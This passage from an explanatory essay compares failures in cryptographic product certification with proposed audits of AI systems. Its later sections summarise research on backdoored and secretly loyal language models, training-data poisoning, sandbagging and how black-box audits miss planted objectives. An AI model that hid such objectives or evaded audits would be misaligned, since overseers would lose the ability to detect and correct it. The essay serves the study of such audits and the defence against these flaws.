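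Reviewers can also measure which lines of code run. Makers of critical flight software do this routinely because the aviation standard DO-178C requires it. In ScreenOS, a list of functions that had run would have included X9.31, because the self-tests ran it at startup. But a line-by-line record would have shown that the loop in `prng_generate` never called it.

Reproducible builds address a different risk, that the product doesn't match the source code the laboratory read. Several people independently compile the same source and compare the resulting files, which should be identical bit for bit. The Tor Project has built its privacy browser this way since 2013. The method would have helped at the software company SolarWinds, where intruders inserted code during the build in 2020 and left the stored source unchanged. It would not have exposed either problem in ScreenOS, because both were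 in the source.

Formal verification uses a computer-checked proof to show that code meets its specification for every possible input, not just those tested. Firefox has used verified code for the elliptic curve Curve25519 since 2017. That year, Katherine Ye, Matthew Green and colleagues verified the mbedTLS library's implementation of HMAC_DRBG, a random number generator from NIST's standard. They proved that the code matches the specification and that, under standard assumptions about the hash function, the specified output looks random.

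A proof that code meets its specification is only as useful as the specification, so a verified copy of Dual_EC would still contain the trapdoor. A proof about Juniper's X9.31 function alone would not have covered the faulty loop, but an attempt to prove that `prng_generate` returns X9.31 output would have failed. Checkoway and colleagues also recommend writing cryptographic code so that a reader can understand each function by itself. They add that any FIPS rules requiring data shared across the whole program make this harder.

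### The cheapest check for each kind of failure

The table gives one case for each of five causes. The checks are easy to choose in hindsight, and a saboteur who knew laboratories used them would try to hide the flaw elsewhere.

| Cause | Case | Cheapest check | Required then? | Required now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed standard | Dual_EC | Ask how the designers chose Q, and reject it without a public recipe | No, and validation required the supplied Q | Not of laboratories, but NIST wants public analysis of any NSA algorithm |
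| Approved function that never runs | X9.31 in ScreenOS | Log calls to X9.31 while the device opens a VPN connection | No, only a source review | No, though vendors can have a complete generator validated |
| Documented error that nobody acted on | Fixed X9.31 keys | Read the security policy and ask how each device gets its key | Reviewers had to read the policy, but no rule banned fixed keys | X9.31 has lost its approval, and laboratories now assess entropy sources |
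| Attack not yet known | EUCLEAK | Time the inversion step with many known nonces | Only as part of a general search for leaks | In effect yes, since evaluators consider published attacks |
| Change after evaluation | The intruder's Q in ScreenOS | Compare the constants in each release with those in the validated one | No | Only if the vendor asks to extend the certificate |

Two of these checks were partly done. Kelsey asked where Q came from, and the CMVP's reviewers had the policies that described fixed keys. In both cases, no rule required anyone to reject the algorithm or the product.

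The intruder also had to change the expected answer in Dual_EC's self-test, so a laboratory that kept a copy of the old answer could have detected the change automatically. But Juniper had not submitted Dual_EC for validation, so no laboratory had a reason to keep a copy.

Logging calls to the approved generator would still be worthwhile today, because validating even a complete generator doesn't show that the product uses it to make its keys.

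### Who found the flaws, and with what access

Outside researchers found most of the flaws. The table groups the cases by what the finders needed.

| Access | What it revealed | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| The published standard | Dual_EC's bias and trapdoor | Cryptographers at universities, Certicom and Microsoft |
| Public keys | Repeated primes from Taiwan's cards; the structure behind ROCA | University researchers |
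| Public security policies, then one vendor's firmware | Fixed X9.31 keys | Cohney and colleagues |
| Firmware | X9.31 never running in ScreenOS | Willem Pinckaers, and Checkoway and colleagues |
| A purchased device | The USB drives' unlocking message; TPM-Fail, Minerva, Titan and EUCLEAK | Security companies and university researchers |
| Published source code | The side channel in CTR_DRBG | University researchers |
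| The vendor's own source code | The intruder's changes to ScreenOS; leftover test data in the YubiKey | Juniper and Yubico |

No testing laboratory appears in the last column. The table overstates their failure, because flaws caught before certification rarely become public, and NIST's figures suggest that laboratories catch many. But the laboratories could have obtained everything in the first column, except perhaps a vendor's full source code in a low-level Common Criteria evaluation. The outsiders' advantage was that they could choose one suspicious component and spend months on it.

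Cohney and colleagues believe they were the first to find exploitable flaws in cryptographic devices by studying the documents that validation produces. NIST told them it was moving towards automated tests for all modules and wanted vendors to take full responsibility for their products' security. Automated tests will find a fixed key only if they examine the code or the vendor's description of it.

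Outside researchers depend on what vendors let them see. Cohney and colleagues needed another vulnerability in Fortinet's product to help them reverse-engineer its software. Checkoway and colleagues had dozens of versions of Juniper's firmware, but without the company's version history, bug reports and emails, they could not learn who had asked for Dual_EC or how Juniper made its Q. A laboratory would need the same records to judge whether a flaw was deliberate, and neither certification system routinely collects them.

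### What AI models found in 2026

AI models have made this kind of outside analysis faster. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a candidate for NIST's next set of quantum-resistant signature standards. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. The model worked from published papers, the same kind of access researchers had when they exposed Dual_EC.

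Claude Mythos found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure that HAWK relies on. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength. Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that its designers withdrew it from NIST's process, and argues that the process worked as it should. That seems right, because NIST had published the design for criticism and nobody had deployed it. By contrast, vendors were already building Dual_EC into products when its trapdoor became widely known.

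Anthropic also reported a faster attack on a version of AES reduced from 10 rounds to 7, but the attack doesn't threaten the full cipher. The model's first runs ended with the conclusion that there was nothing easy to find, and it found the attack only after a researcher had repeatedly told it to look for something new. If evaluators use AI to look for flaws, a model's report that it found none is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

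Checking the results has become the slow part. The attack on HAWK was easy to confirm because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers a key. The AES attack can't be run in practice, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct.

Other results suggest that these successes were not isolated. On CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, five models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and 6 to 12 of the full-strength ones, according to The Hacker News (2026). The benchmark's creators suggest using it to test candidate schemes before deployment (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*). Anthropic says its model had earlier found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries. Such errors are closer to the ones that laboratories missed in validated products.

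The findings may soon affect algorithms that NIST has already approved. In December 2026, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies say unreleased models found the weaknesses, and that they plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027. They are withholding their methods, so outside cryptographers can't yet check these results as they could the attack on HAWK.

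## Would certification of AI systems repeat these failures?

Certification of AI systems would probably repeat several of these failures. Under most current rules and proposals, the developer chooses the assessor, pays for the assessment and supplies much of the evidence. Audits feasible today are also better at finding mistakes than at detecting deliberate concealment. But auditors can study an AI model in ways that a smart-card laboratory can't study a chip, and in one experiment most teams found a planted flaw when they had enough access.

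An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the model responds well to a collection of examples. The developer chooses the examples and the training method, but nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line. An AI system is the product built around one or more models.

### The EU AI Act: mostly self-assessment

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or identifies people by their faces. A developer has to show that a system meets them before selling it. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

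For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment, the developer assesses its own system and nobody outside the company has to examine the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. Under the procedure in *Annex VI*, the developer checks its quality management system and compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements. It also confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the product after sale match those documents.

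Developers of biometric systems, which recognise people by features such as their faces, need an outside assessor called a notified body unless they fully apply the official European standards. AI in lifts and other products that already have safety rules goes through the product's existing assessment.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body starts by examining the quality management system and the technical documents, with full access to the training and test data where necessary. It can ask for more evidence, and it must run its own tests if the developer's are unsatisfactory. It may examine the trained model's weights only after all other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. By contrast, a FIPS 140 laboratory reads the source code even at the lowest security level. Access to the training data is still valuable, because a planted flaw can be easier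 to find there than in the model.

The developer normally chooses the notified body and must declare in writing that it hasn't applied to another. This stops a developer from applying to several at once and keeping the most favourable answer, but not from choosing one with a reputation for leniency. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, a public authority does the assessment instead.

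The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) goes further for some large companies. Its provision covers AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of a very large online platform. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission appoints the notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the work immediately if it performs badly. The developer still pays the notified body directly but no longer chooses it. This is close to having the scheme assign laboratories, though few systems outside biometrics are likely to need an outside assessment.

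No one can yet judge how strict these assessments will be. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules for the listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed the rules partly because the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

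The law presumes that a system that follows these standards meets the corresponding requirements. An assessor who correctly applies a flawed standard may therefore pass a flawed system, as laboratories did with Dual_EC. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness from the organisations that write the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

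### ISO/IEC 42001: certifying the organisation

A company can also get a certificate for how it manages AI. ISO describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. The certification company TÜV NORD says the standard doesn't specify how to design an individual AI system. Under the standard, an organisation sets objectives, assigns controls, monitors the results and audits itself.

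As with other management certificates, the organisation being certified hires and pays the certification body. The auditors look at procedures and records and don't have to test any model. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the auditors' competence (ISO, 2025). According to the standards retailer iTeh, it also covers how much time an audit should take, follow-up audits, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates.

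A company with sound procedures could hold an ISO 42001 certificate while one of its models contained a backdoor. The certificate would still be accurate because it covers only the organisation. But buyers have misread narrower claims, and a customer who sees "ISO 42001 certified" next to a chatbot may well assume that someone tested the chatbot.

### Graded audits of frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for testing the most advanced models, and it defines four AI assurance levels. Like the EALs, these levels measure how thorough the checking was, but the audit covers the whole company, including models it uses only internally. That would make it harder for a developer to leave an awkward component out of scope, the way Hikvision left out its cameras' network.

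| Level | What auditors can see | Estimated cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers from several versions of the model, plus some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Differences between documents and practice, and any intentional concealment |
| 2 | Parts of the model's internals, samples of training records and data, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
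| 3 | All models, training data and relevant decisions, over several years | Several million dollars a year | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion between several parties, tampered hardware |
| 4 | The same, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

The last column lists what each level can't rule out, which is an improvement on the older certificates. Patel complains that a Common Criteria evaluation produces detailed knowledge about what the laboratory tested well or badly, then reduces it to the single word "certified".

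That list also shows the main weakness of the audits available now. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They write that auditors at these levels may find errors but are less likely to detect intentional deception. A level 1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. The laboratories that validated ScreenOS were in a similar position when Juniper stated in its security policy that X9.31 generated the keys.

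Even Level 2 would be more thorough than most product evaluations. Auditors would repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, interview staff about how they make decisions in practice, and look for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They would also check that the model on sale is the one they examined.

Brundage and colleagues propose several protections against lenient auditing. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. From level 3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit. But the levels recommended for now lack this rule, so the auditor can still depend on the developer for its next contract.

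### Searching for secret loyalties

Some researchers want auditors to look for deliberate flaws, such as secret loyalties. A model has a secret loyalty if it covertly advances the interests of one person or group while appearing to serve its users normally. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that such models could help a leader seize power, for instance if an army or a government relied on them. They propose that auditors examine models along with their training data and training code.

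This is closer to a search for backdoors than anything FIPS 140 requires. It is still a proposal, with no standard method, no official scheme and no agreement on who would pay. An auditor hired by the developer would also face a conflict of interest if the developer's leadership were the suspected beneficiary.

### How the proposals compare with the older schemes

| | Common Criteria and FIPS 140 | AI Act with a notified body | ISO/IEC 42001 | Frontier audits |
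|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The vendor | The developer | The organisation | Possibly the developer at levels 1 and 2, someone else from level 3 |
| Who chooses the assessor? | The vendor | Usually the developer | The organisation | Not settled, with proposed limits on shopping around |
| What are the requirements? | A list of functions or algorithms | The Act's general requirements and standards, most of them unfinished | Procedures | The company's own claims, regulations and the auditor's criteria |
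| How important are documents? | Very, though laboratories also test the product | Very | Almost everything | Very at level 1, less above it |
| How do assessors look for attacks? | Mostly known ones, except at high levels | At the assessor's discretion so far | They don't | Standard tests at level 1, a wider search above it |
| What happens after a change? | The new version is uncertified until someone reviews it | The notified body reviews changes that could affect compliance | Follow-up audits of procedures | Findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold |

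Under the AI Act, a system that keeps learning after sale doesn't need a new assessment if the developer planned the changes in advance and described them in its documents. This avoids the choice between a patched product and a certified one. But the system in use may behave differently from the one the assessor saw, and the buyer has to trust that the developer predicted the differences correctly.

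Frontier models change even more often. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want automatic monitoring between full audits. For software in general, Patel suggests certifying the process that produces each version and testing a sample of versions, or certifying a small core that rarely changes. He admits that either approach would give up part of what a certificate now means.

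Models are easier to keep track of than other products in one respect. Their weights are a file, so an auditor can record its checksum and later detect a change to even a single number. But the checksum doesn't cover the instructions, filters and tools that the developer puts around the model, and these can change its behaviour a great deal.

### Requirements for behaviour that nobody wrote down

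Patel argues that a learned function doesn't fit Common Criteria's method. Evaluators can check a list of cipher suites one at a time, but there is no such list for a model's behaviour, and people typically discover failures that nobody had specified. Patel finds it unclear what a requirement for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, should contain.

The FIPS 140 tests have the same difficulty. A known-answer test works because an encryption algorithm has only one correct output for each input. A model asked to summarise a contract could give thousands of acceptable answers, and a subtly dishonest summary may look like any of them.

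Common Criteria evaluators already test biometric systems, which commonly rely on machine learning. The ISO 19989 series adapts Common Criteria to these systems. The requirement is an error rate, so evaluators measure how often the system accepts the wrong person. They also try to fool it with photographs or masks.

An error rate is good evidence about accidental mistakes but poor evidence about deliberate ones. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a message contains a particular string of eight random letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so a million random tries would have roughly one chance in 209,000 of including the right one. The measured error rate would almost certainly be the same as for a model without the trigger.

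Other attempts to certify machine learning have mostly started outside Common Criteria:

- *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes an audit catalogue from the testing company TÜV Austria and the university in Linz. It covers data quality, secure software development and ethics, among other subjects, but at first only for low-risk systems that learn from labelled examples.
- *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (2023) proposes separate checks of the training data, the training process and the model in operation. It also points out that the surrounding application matters. A privacy attack may fail if the application reveals only the predicted category, even when the model has no specific protection.
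- Patel cites work by Lopez-Flores and Muñoz (2025) on keeping certification evidence up to date while a learning system changes. It deals with maintaining a certificate and leaves open what the certificate should claim in the first place.

### A proof that some backdoors can't be detected

The theory of backdoored generators has a counterpart for AI models. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to reverse any decision by changing small details of the application. The researchers prove that the company can do this in two ways, under different assumptions.

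The first method works with any classifier. The company adds a hidden check that looks for a digital signature in the least important details of an application and reverses the decision if the signature is valid. Someone who can only submit applications has no feasible way to find even one on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. The proof assumes only that nobody can forge the signatures. Someone who reads the weights might notice the check, but couldn't use it without the company's secret key.

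The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The company follows the normal training procedure on honest data, but secretly skews the random numbers that the procedure uses. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, one of them closely related to the problems behind quantum-resistant encryption. It covers some simple models that pass their inputs through a layer of random numbers, but not the much deeper networks behind chatbots.

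The skewed numbers play the same role as Dual_EC's Q, which also looked like a random choice. A similar remedy would defeat the second method, with the bank supplying the random numbers and able to verify that the company had used them. Without this, even a complete record of the training would not be enough, because the company carried out every other step honestly.

It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and a different group of colleagues showed how to do this for models that learn certain simple kinds of function. The approach resembles hashing a generator's output with a random salt, because in both cases the user can disrupt a backdoor without knowing whether one exists.

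These theorems show what a skilled saboteur could do in principle, not that anyone has done it or that cruder backdoors are equally hard to find.

### What auditors found when researchers planted a flaw

AI researchers have planted a known flaw in a model and asked several teams to find it, an experiment that product certification still lacks. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues, is the best-known example, published by Anthropic in March 2025. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the programs that grade its answers during training, including by exploiting the programs' supposed quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They also trained the model to conceal this aim.

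Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found it. The fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not. The successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

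This is encouraging for audits with deep access, but four teams are a small sample. The teams also knew they were looking for something, while a laboratory doing its tenth routine evaluation of the year may not look as hard. And the training data included documents about the quirks, which a dishonest developer could remove before handing the data over.

In a newer experiment, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested what auditors can find from the outside. They gave small open models a secret loyalty to one politician. Under narrow conditions, the models encouraged users to commit extreme harmful acts that would benefit that politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. In new conversations that met those conditions, the three main models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time.

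The researchers then tried five ways to get the models to reveal it, such as asking directly or writing the start of a confession for the models to continue. They gave the auditors different amounts of information.

| What the auditor knew | Success with direct questions | Success with the other four methods |
|---|---|---|
| The model might have a hidden objective | 0% | 0% |
| The model might have a secret loyalty | 0% | 0% |
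| The circumstances in which it would act on the loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| Whom the model served | 10–17% | 0–13% |

The table covers the three main models. Across these and four further variants, the auditors in the first three rows collected 3,150 answers with no detections. An automated auditing program, which holds whole conversations with the model, also couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones at these levels of knowledge.

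False alarms were a problem even when auditors knew both the politician and the circumstances. With that information, the automated program brought out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits of the main models, but the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before the researchers had trained it at all.

The last row of the table suggests that an auditor could try to identify whom a model serves by asking it the same 30 direct questions about each of 1,000 prominent people. Models can answer millions of questions, so asking these 30,000 by computer would be inexpensive. At a success rate of 10% or more, the questions about the person it serves would probably produce several suspicious answers.

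This might not work well outside the experiment. The beneficiary would have to be on the list, and someone would have to check the suspicious answers by hand. Lamerton and Roger also trained three variants in which the planted examples made up a smaller share of the data. On these variants, direct questions naming the politician succeeded at most 3% of the time, although the models still acted on the loyalty in more than half of the relevant conversations.

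Auditors can also change one detail and compare the results. When Lamerton and Roger gave one model the right circumstances and the right politician, their five methods succeeded 18% of the time. With four other politicians, the methods succeeded 4% to 8% of the time. Comparing outputs in this way could not have exposed Dual_EC's trapdoor.

Examining a model's internal activity may be more promising than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who detected one well-known type of planted backdoor with a simple statistical test on that activity. Nobody yet knows whether this would work on a model trained to evade such tests. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors can survive ordinary safety training, and that training a model against attacks can teach it to hide a backdoor better.

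### Checking the data and keeping the records

Checks on the training process can reveal flaws that tests of the finished model miss. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read 100 random conversations from the training data and rate how worrying each one was. The model identified planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although its ratings became less precise as that share fell. At about 3%, a sample of 100 conversations contains about three planted ones on average and has a 96% chance of containing at least one.

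These examples were easy to recognise because they openly encouraged extreme acts. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. A saboteur may also need very little data. Souly and colleagues, cited by Lamerton and Roger, found that about 250 planted documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of moderate size. If those were hidden among ten million others, a random sample of 100 would have about a 0.25% chance of including one, so auditors would have to screen the whole collection by computer.

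Reviewing each dataset separately might also fail. In principle, a dataset that has little effect alone could create a hidden backdoor when combined with another that looks harmless, and a reviewer who tested them separately might pass both. Composite evaluation of smart cards leaves a similar gap between the chip and the finished card.

Process checks also help even when reviewers notice nothing wrong. They can deter tampering, because an employee who wants to plant a flaw must also explain or falsify the records of who added and approved the data. They also preserve the kind of evidence that researchers lacked in the Juniper case. If a developer keeps its training data, code, random numbers and approvals, an investigator who later finds a backdoor has a chance of tracing its source. The same records would show which other models came from the same data, while the equivalent search for chips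 affected by ROCA took a great deal of work.

The AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 are therefore more useful against hidden flaws than their lack of model testing suggests, if assessors check the records themselves and not only the procedure for keeping them. A notified body can ask for the training data. A level 2 auditor would see samples of the data and the training records, and at level 3 the records would carry cryptographic proof that they match the actual training.

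Records are much weaker evidence if the company planted the flaw, since the same people may control the data, the training and the records. Level 4 is meant for this case. Several audit teams would work independently, inspect buildings without warning and offer rewards to whistleblowers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought such audits might become feasible in late 2027 if large investments began soon.
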